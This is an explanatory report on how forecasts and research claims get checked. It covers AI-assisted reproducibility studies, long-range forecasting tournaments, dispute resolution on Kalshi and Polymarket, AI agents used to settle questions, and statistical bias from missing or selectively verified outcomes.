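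*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models simulated study participants. The models had some ability to identify findings that had failed to replicate with real people. Their simulated answers are not new evidence about people, so this is another form of prediction rather than replication.

### What language models speed up

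Language models can already do much of a reanalysis. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a specific claim and the data for each of 180 SCORE studies, and had it write and run its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them. In 80% of those it reached the same conclusion as the paper, and in 24% its effect size was within 0.05 of the original.

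For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts. The model agreed with the paper's conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because it was told to test the claim using the paper, whereas the humans could choose their own approach. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts', so it may have followed the original analyses too closely to be a demanding test of robustness.

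In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers that people had already verified as reproducible, but withheld the results and original code. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85–91% of the time. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the errors to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, which human reanalysts would also have struggled with.

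These systems speed up reproduction and robustness testing. The human reanalysis of 100 papers involved 507 analysts over several years, while a model can work on many papers at once. For replication, the gain depends on whether suitable new data already exist. Such data existed for 66 of the 164 papers that SCORE replicated, and Kohler and colleagues mention one project in which agents look for them. For the other 98, researchers had to collect new data, and faster analysis does little to shorten that process.

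## What becomes of forecasts about the distant future?

A published finding may never be tested again, whereas a forecast about 2050 has a date that is certain to arrive. Even then, somebody will have to find out what happened and decide whether it matches what the forecaster meant decades earlier.

### How a long-range question can fail

Metaculus asks question writers for the day when forecasting closes and the day when an answer should be available. The wording should be clear enough that readers agree, before and after the event, on what counts. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one asks for the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a yearly report on political rights and civil liberties. That question will have a definite answer if someone still publishes the report in 2050 and uses a comparable scale. *Forecasting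 Our World in Data* describes a Metaculus tournament whose questions reach up to a century ahead and likewise depend on one publisher's figures.

Data can go missing within months. In the hand-checked sample of 100 questions from Bosse and colleagues, three deserved annulment, and all three lacked data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. None of these questions had run for more than about three months.

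A forecast's wording can also become ambiguous by the time someone checks it. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, that came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another, from 1967, predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would reach 370,000 megawatts in 2000. Muehlhauser considers this precise enough to check, but the Community had six member countries in 1967 and fifteen in 2000, so the checker has to choose which countries to include.

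One remedy for vague wording is to name a judge in advance. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question on whether a disputed nuclear technology would prove effective before 2019. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, three physicists would vote. This works over a few years, but over fifty the judges may die or lose interest, and forecasters have to predict the judges' psychology as well as the technology.

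Only Metaculus' own administrators can resolve its questions, so a question about 2100 also needs Metaculus, which opened in 2015, or a successor to exist then. If a question has a 1% chance each year of losing its data, its meaning or anyone able to resolve it, 90% of ten-year questions can still be resolved when they come due, but only 78% of 25-year questions and 47% of 75-year questions.

Some questions resolve on time even though the date they ask about is still censored, meaning it is known only to fall after a cutoff. Metaculus asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, with 29 March 2022 as the last date on the scale. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as "after 29 March 2022".

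### How many long-range questions get an answer?

About 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, but that figure covers questions of every length. Neither Metaculus nor any similar platform seems to have published what share of long-dated questions have been resolved, been annulled or remain open. A useful table would group questions by planned length, because a list of closed questions over-represents those that resolved early. There is also little evidence on how accuracy varies with time horizon. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses records from public forecasting sites, but reaches only limited conclusions and calls for more and better data.

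In a 2022 tournament with questions running as far as 2100, 38 of 172 questions (22%) had known outcomes by mid-2025. Most of the others were not yet due. In a study of nuclear weapons and national borders, all 82 questions had an outcome after 25 years, though a few remained open to dispute. Governments and journalists keep track of nuclear tests and borders whether or not anyone has made a forecast, so questions on these topics can still be resolved after an unusually long time.

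### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts in its grant-making. A new experiment would take at least ten years, so he looked for forecasts whose target dates had already passed. He found a few systematic evaluations, considered grading some collections himself, and then commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

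Vague wording and missing data were only two of Muehlhauser's seven reasons. The others apply even to forecasts that someone can check. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and without them it is hard to interpret a set of predictions of which half came true, since the forecaster may have been 90% sure of each or only 50% sure. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the questions were hard. Incentives were weak or unclear, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked the results. Few studies could show why one forecast did better than another. It was also unclear how much any of this applied to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts.

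A forecast can be hard to judge even after its outcome is known. One made in 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Because the forecast gave no margin of error, nobody can say whether missing by about 10 parts per million was a success or a failure.

Another problem with the commissioned study was that it read every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year, which led to odd verdicts on forecasts that meant something else. The fraction of old forecasts that can be resolved therefore depends heavily on how willing the checker is to reinterpret them.

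### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he collected numerical long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on expert judgment. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

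Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 0.1. The events were so unlikely that 65% of all answers were zero.

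The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" is a rule that always forecasts zero. "Base rate" gives every country the frequency observed over the period, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
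| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, but even at 25 years the forecasters beat both rules. Experts did clearly better than non-experts on nuclear weapons. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference on borders, where errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

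The evidence for the nuclear experts is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Across both years and all three horizons, ten of the 126 outcomes were positive, and five of those were for Pakistan. The significance tests treat the 126 outcomes as independent, even though someone who understood Pakistan in 1997 would have been right about it at all three horizons.

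The questions may also have been easy. A follow-up on the same data, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports AUC, the chance that a country where the event happened had received a higher probability than one where it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. For nuclear weapons at 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Scores that high suggest either easy questions or very gifted forecasters, and the follow-up's best guess is a mixture of the two. Still, the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out that Tetlock and colleagues assessed predictions systematically, whereas others had picked out a good or bad example.

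### Testing forecasts on 150 years of economic data

Economists can avoid the wait by using early data to forecast later years that are already on record. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 series from up to 18 countries, including growth, inflation and interest rates, each covering roughly 150 years. They fitted six statistical models to the first 48 years and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated the process until the end of the record.

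Each model gave a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The table shows how often the range did so for two of the simplest models. In one, a variable drifts back towards its average, which suits growth or inflation. In the other, a random walk, the variable is as likely to rise as to fall from its current value, which suits interest rates. The figures are for the median series, with the middle half of all series in brackets.

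| Horizon | Growth, inflation and similar | Interest rates and similar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West consider the models reasonably reliable at 10 and 25 years but find none reliable at 50. However, they had very little data for testing 50-year forecasts. Each country's record contains at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. With only two periods, even a perfect model would miss both about 10% of the time. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because the same wars and depressions affected most of them.

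Researchers also made these 1918 forecasts retrospectively. They chose the models knowing what the twentieth century had been like, used figures that statisticians had since revised, and covered only countries whose records survived. The results therefore show that a simple model can give a well-calibrated range for a slow-moving average, which is much easier than predicting an event that has never happened.

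### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on forecasting unprecedented events from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, among other things. Because that outcome won't be known for decades, the organisers scored the most distant forecasts partly by how well participants predicted each other's views.

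Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the other group, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to persuade did not materially change either group's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checks the forecasts on the 38 questions with known outcomes and finds that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome in three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

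| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, each of these four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a little under 3 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1, but they are closer to a single event, because all four followed from language models improving faster than expected.

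The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate only on AI.

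Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

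The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists.

This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-range forecasts. Scores based on 38 questions, many of them about related events, are a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens any measured correlation. More importantly, the institute could compare short-run accuracy only with people's opinions about 2100, because nobody knows yet how accurate those opinions are. Even if the best short-run forecasters had all put the risk of extinction at 1%, their agreement would support that figure only if their skill carries over to such questions.

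### Does short-run skill carry over?

Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides meliorists and sceptics. Meliorists expect some topics to stay predictable for decades and some people to keep an advantage in predicting them. They can point to the nuclear experts, who had the better scores at every horizon, and to the Good Judgment Project, a series of short-range tournaments run by Tetlock's team. Muehlhauser reproduces unpublished results from the project in which superforecasters were roughly as accurate about 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at 375 days. Meliorists argue that past records deserve some weight unless one is certain that a break in history has made them worthless.

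Sceptics reply that small, unmeasurable differences in the present grow until they outweigh whatever the forecaster knows. On this view, the nuclear experts were lucky in their topic and period, and the border experts are more typical. A single nuclear war could also have reversed the ranking of experts and non-experts. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

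Long-range forecasts also require adding up risk over time. Short questions never test this, so someone could be excellent at one-year questions and still get it wrong. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. By this standard, most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest. The formula assumes a constant risk, though, so a forecaster who expects the risk to fall is right to depart from it.

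The evidence so far supports the meliorists on a narrow range of topics, including nuclear proliferation. Building a bomb takes years, leaves traces and follows steps that specialists know, while secession follows no comparable set of steps. Human extinction has no past cases to learn from, so success in forecasting nuclear proliferation is weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

More decisive evidence would require the same people to answer questions on the same topics at several horizons. Sceptics and meliorists would both help choose the questions, so that neither side could complain that they were too easy or too hard. Tetlock and colleagues want each side to state its predictions in advance. Sceptics might predict that experts will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and meliorists that they will have an advantage of 0.20, give or take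 0.15. An advantage of 0.4, the size found for nuclear weapons, would then differ from the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin, and from the meliorists' prediction by about 1.3 times theirs.

The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then test whether the people who were most accurate by 2025 are still the most accurate at five to eight years. This will directly test whether accuracy carries over to longer forecasts, though over a much shorter period than forecasts for 2100 cover.

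Outcomes by 2030 may do less to settle the argument about extinction, because they can favour one group only if the groups predicted different things. Experts and superforecasters both expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so that count can't favour either group. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

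## Who decides when an outcome is disputed or ambiguous?

To check a forecast, someone must decide what happened and whether that is what the question meant. Metaculus staff make both decisions for their platform, and little money depends on them. Far more money depends on them in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 26 cents therefore means that traders put the probability at roughly 26%. Of the two dominant markets, Kalshi, a US exchange, settles doubtful cases itself under its own rules, while Polymarket leaves them to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.

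### Decisions by staff or by an exchange

Metaculus can correct a mistaken resolution fairly easily, because its administrators only need to resolve the question again and recalculate the scores, whereas an exchange will already have paid the wrong people.

Every Kalshi contract names in advance the source that will determine its outcome, such as a sports league or a government statistics office. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange takes from one hour to more than twelve to settle a market after it closes, usually depending on when the source's data arrive. A committee of Kalshi's board can rule on unclear cases. If nobody can establish the outcome, Kalshi may settle the contract at the last traded price.

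Kalshi's traders can ask for a settlement but cannot formally appeal one (Shepstone, 2026, *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*). In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly graded several contracts on American football, including one on whether the San Francisco 49ers, who won 12 games, would win more than 10.5. Kalshi at first refunded only the original stakes, and paid the full $1 per contract after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views.

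### How Polymarket settles a question

According to Polymarket's documentation, staff decide the outcomes on its US platform. On its international platform, anyone can propose an outcome, and holders of the UMA token vote only if other people object twice.

| Step | Time added |
|---|---|
| Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, usually $750 | No fixed time |
| Anyone may challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond | 2 hours |
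| After one challenge, someone makes a new proposal, which is open to challenge again | At least 2 hours |
| After a second challenge, people argue the case in UMA's chat channels | 24–48 hours |
| UMA holders vote | About 48 hours |

If nobody objects to a proposed outcome, a Polymarket market pays out about two hours after the proposal. A disputed market takes four to six days in all. The proposal may come some time after the event, so *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules.

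If nobody challenges a proposal, the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. If someone successfully challenges a wrong proposal, the proposer loses the whole $750 bond. If challengers catch every error, proposing for the reward alone is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 99.3% sure of the outcome.

When a vote upholds a proposal, the proposer also receives half of the challenger's bond, or $375. If a winning challenger gets the same terms, a challenger with no other stake needs to be at least two-thirds sure of winning to expect to break even. A trader with 10,000 contracts that a successful challenge would make worth $10,000 needs only a 7% chance. A trader with 100 contracts needs a 61% chance, so small traders will let many doubtful results stand.

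On Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours, even if it is wrong. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers that got a wrong result this way.

Each token counts as one vote, so large holders have more influence. Voters commit to an answer before seeing the others', and those in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority. The theory is that people who can't coordinate will all choose the truth, because they expect everyone else to choose it. This works well for the score of a football match, but when a rule has two defensible readings, voters earn tokens by guessing which one the others will prefer.

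### A suit, a bitcoin sale and a peace deal

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in public in a "suit" between 22 May and 30 June. The market drew $237 million in trading (The Defiant, *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, 2026). Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). People proposed both "yes" and "no", others challenged both, and the vote went to "no". Losing traders complained that a few large holders had imposed their interpretation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. Everyone could see the photographs, so waiting for more evidence would not have helped.

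The Defiant reported on a Polymarket dispute over evidence that arrived one day after the deadline. Traders had bet more than $60 million on whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Two proposals to resolve the contract as "no" were challenged. Polymarket then told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and they voted "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" objected that the date of the sale should decide the outcome, not the date of the disclosure. The equivalent contract for 30 June had already resolved as "yes" without a dispute. Polymarket's record therefore implies that Strategy first sold bitcoin in June, although the company had sold some in May.

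The largest dispute of 2026 was over Polymarket's contracts on whether the US and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal by various dates. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* puts total trading at $478.9 million, of which $177.4 million was on the contract for 15 June. A qualifying agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", and a temporary ceasefire did not count.

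On the weekend before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum. It declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Traders who had bet on "yes" argued that both governments had confirmed a deal in time, President Trump by calling it "complete" and Iran through its Supreme National Security Council. Their opponents replied that a memorandum with a 60-day negotiating deadline was temporary, and that the official signing came only on 17 June. That day Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them", as quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). By then more than 99% of the voting power had gone to "yes", which became the official outcome. The losing traders threatened to sue.

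One of them, Omer Aganihu, calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and that all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three of the crypto wallets that voted "yes" to bets on "yes". Since 99% of the votes were in favour, nearly all the other votes must also have been "yes", so concentration alone doesn't explain the result. It could still have influenced the other voters, because a small holder who expected the large ones to vote "yes" would expect to lose tokens by voting "no".

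Trading continued throughout the dispute. 杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that the 15 June contract had drawn $66 million by about the time the dispute began. If that figure is comparable with the final $177.4 million, most of the trading came afterwards, when people were betting on how UMA holders would vote. A price during a dispute is therefore poor evidence of whether the event happened.

### How often disputes occur

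Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed markets among the 140,582 in Polymarket's records in late October 2025, or 0.4%. The records include markets that were still open, so the share among closed markets was somewhat higher. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that about 1.5% of proposals made to UMA are disputed. Fewer reach a vote, because the first challenge only leads to a new proposal.

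Disputed markets tend to be large. The 558 disputed markets had drawn $972 million in trading, about a quarter of it in the market on Zelensky's suit. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) puts all betting on Polymarket up to mid-March 2026 at $54.4 billion. Even compared with this later total, the disputed markets account for 1.8% of the money, more than four times their share of the number of markets.

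The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025. But the number of markets has grown even faster. *Whether Is Not When* covers 2.37 million markets up to September 2026, which would have produced about 9,400 disputes at the 2025 rate of 0.4%. The share of markets that are disputed has therefore probably fallen.

These counts don't show how often a vote overturned the original proposal or how many unchallenged results were wrong. Kalshi doesn't seem to publish a comparable dispute rate.

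### Four causes and their remedies

Definitions meant to clarify vague wording can still surprise people. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and many traders who had bet on an invasion expected to be paid. Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as an operation "intended to establish control" over territory, so the market resolved as "no". According to Shepstone, more than $10.5 million was at stake.

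Better wording may also prevent fewer disputes than expected. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them later disputed, and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold and how the press reports them. But the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, may have missed ambiguities that a careful lawyer would have found.

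Ranking sources beforehand helps when they conflict. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports contracts, puts the sport's governing body first, then the official website or data feed, then a list of news organisations. Revisions made after the contract expires don't count. These rules give a definite answer, but if officials later disqualify the winner for doping, the contract will still have paid out on the wrong athlete.

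Prediction markets need a fallback for unforeseen events. Organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes, Polymarket's market on the title could pay out on only one name. For a cancelled match, UMA has a special answer meaning that no answer is possible. In markets with several candidates, accounts authorised by Polymarket can also settle the question in an emergency, according to ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*.

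When an outcome is disputed or ambiguous, the exchange Kalshi often settles the contract at a market price. In February 2026 it halted trading in a contract on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later settled it at the last price before his death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the exchange then added this method to its general rulebook for any contract whose main subject dies. The settlement price determines how the money is divided, but it reflects what traders believed rather than what happened.

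No wording can protect a market against a manipulated vote by token holders. In March 2025, Polymarket had more than $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. Nobody had confirmed a deal, but the market resolved as "yes" after one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and gave no refunds.

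Conflicts of interest are common in these votes. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, summarised by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. Lambur told DL News that UMA's voters generally treat people with large positions in ambiguous markets "with suspicion", but those people can still vote.

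UMA's designers intended corrupting a vote to cost more than it could earn. Shepstone's figures from early 2026 cast doubt on this. All UMA tokens in circulation were worth about $44 million, so a majority would have cost about $22 million, while traders had about $330 million on Polymarket. Buying that many tokens would raise their price, but an attacker needs only a majority of the tokens used to vote. One obvious remedy is to bar voters who hold contracts in the market, but this is hard while voters are anonymous. The other is to take the decision away from token holders.

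Some questions can be settled without a vote. Polymarket settles bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall by comparing two average prices from an automatic feed, so the same observations always give the same result. This method can't settle a question like whether a peace is permanent, because no feed can supply the answer.

### Can AI systems settle questions?

Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each outcome, and when they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cast a further vote. Bosse and colleagues estimated a 4.9% error rate from a hand-checked sample of 100, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

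The agents were especially unlikely to annul questions. The sample suggests that about 4% of the 1,499 questions, or about 60, should have been annulled. The system annulled five, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

That 4% is about half of Metaculus' historical rate, but the AI-written questions were all short-term, and automatic filters had selected them from 14,073 drafts. Expert forecasters still rejected 12 of the 149 questions they read (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some flaws never matter because the outcome is clear anyway.

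Questions are hardest for the agents when the right answer is that something obscure did not happen. If the US had attacked Greenland, the news would have covered it widely, so an agent can conclude from the lack of reports that it didn't happen. But the US Treasury may add five names to a sanctions list without anyone reporting it, so the agent has to search the list itself, and many agents are bad at using searchable databases.

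Kota tested whether several models together do better than one, using 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Three inexpensive models read the same search results and voted, with confident answers given more weight. They matched Kalshi's decision 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some that had been right switched to the answers of confident models that were wrong.

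More usefully, the models' confidence showed which questions were safe to automate. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Their overall score implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest, which Kota would send to people. Newer models would probably do better, but a 2.1% error rate on the easy questions is still higher than the share of Polymarket's markets that anyone disputes.

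Disputed cases are a harder test for AI models than undisputed ones. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 of Polymarket's disputes and let them search only for information from before UMA's voters had settled each one. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, gave the same answer as the voters in 89.6% of cases. The figure measures agreement with the voters rather than accuracy, since a model that rejected a manipulated result would count as wrong.

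### Strict wording or discretion?

Strict rules let traders predict how a question will be settled and let anyone check the decision later. But they sometimes settle a different question from the one people care about, as with Strategy's bitcoin. Waiting longer for evidence would often make this less likely. A rule that counted any sale made by 31 May and disclosed by the end of June would have given the right answer, but if there had been no sale, traders on the "no" side would have had to wait another month for their money. A forecasting platform or an AI benchmark doesn't hold anyone's winnings, so it can wait longer.

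Letting someone use judgment can produce a sensible answer when a question's wording doesn't settle the outcome, but sensible people can disagree. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on whether the singer Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi, whose rules excluded dancing in the background, judged the outcome unclear and paid 26 cents for each "yes" contract. Polymarket, which relied partly on credible news reports, paid $1.

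Polymarket's vote doesn't remove the staff's discretion either. Staff can publish a clarification after trading begins, as they did for Strategy, and Shepstone cites an analysis that found UMA's voters had never voted against one. According to Polymarket's documentation, a clarification cannot change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but the staff who write the clarification also judge what that intent was.

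Discretion is easier to defend when the person deciding gains nothing from the result and someone else can overrule them. By that standard, Metaculus' staff are better placed than UMA's voters. Kalshi falls somewhere between, because it writes the rules, applies them and runs the business, but answers to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In October 2025, Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) changed how the exchange would determine election contracts it had already listed. When Kalshi tried in July 2026 to force the closure of certain existing contracts, the CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the move and required Kalshi to honour open trades involving Michigan residents. The order limited the exchange's use of emergency powers but did not rule on whether an event had happened.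 The CFTC began consulting on broader rules for such contracts in March 2026.

Researchers who use market records as ground truth can avoid some of these problems by recording the event, the evidence and the verdict separately. For Strategy, the entries would be a sale between 26 and 31 May, a disclosure on 1 June, and an official answer of "no".

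## When do resolved cases mislead about the unresolved ones?

Even if every verdict is right, the resolved cases may differ from the unresolved ones. Suppose a company's analysts have made 1,000 claims, 200 have resolved, and 140 of those (70%) were correct. Whether 70% is a good estimate for all 1,000 depends on why those 200 resolved and the other 800 didn't.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

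Statisticians classify missing outcomes by what makes them missing.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of resolving. This would be true if someone had drawn the 200 claims by lottery and checked them.
- Outcomes are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded features of the case. For example, checkers might pick more easy claims than hard ones but draw lots within each group.
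- Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance depends on the answer itself, even among cases with the same recorded features. For example, whether a customer rates a service often depends on the rating she would give.

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because outcomes that are missing at random can still distort the overall average. The 70% is a fair estimate in the first case. In the second it may be wrong, but analysts can correct it. In the third, the resolved cases don't show how wrong it is or in which direction. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites evidence that people with extreme opinions are the most likely to review a product, and that people with extreme earnings are the least likely to report them in a survey.

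### When a test result decides who gets checked

Doctors measure the accuracy of a medical test by comparing it with a gold standard, a more reliable procedure that is often invasive. For prostate cancer, the test measures a protein in the blood and the gold standard is a biopsy. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the protein is above some threshold, so they rarely learn which men below it have cancer. The resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

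Here is a hypothetical test on 1,000 people:

| | Has the disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 80 | 90 |
| Tests negative | 20 | 810 |

Suppose 100 sick people and 900 healthy people take a test. It is positive for 80 of the sick people, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is 80%. It is negative for 810 of the healthy people, so its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 90%. Doctors then check everyone who tested positive but only a random tenth of those who tested negative, and find 2 sick people and 81 healthy ones in that tenth. Among the people they checked, sensitivity is 80/82, or 98%, and specificity is 81/171, or 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the general rule that this kind of selective checking makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

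Begg and Greenes' method assumes that unchecked people have the disease as often as checked people with the same test result. Each checked negative then counts as ten people, which restores the 20 and the 810. The method fails if doctors use symptoms they don't record to choose which negatives to check.

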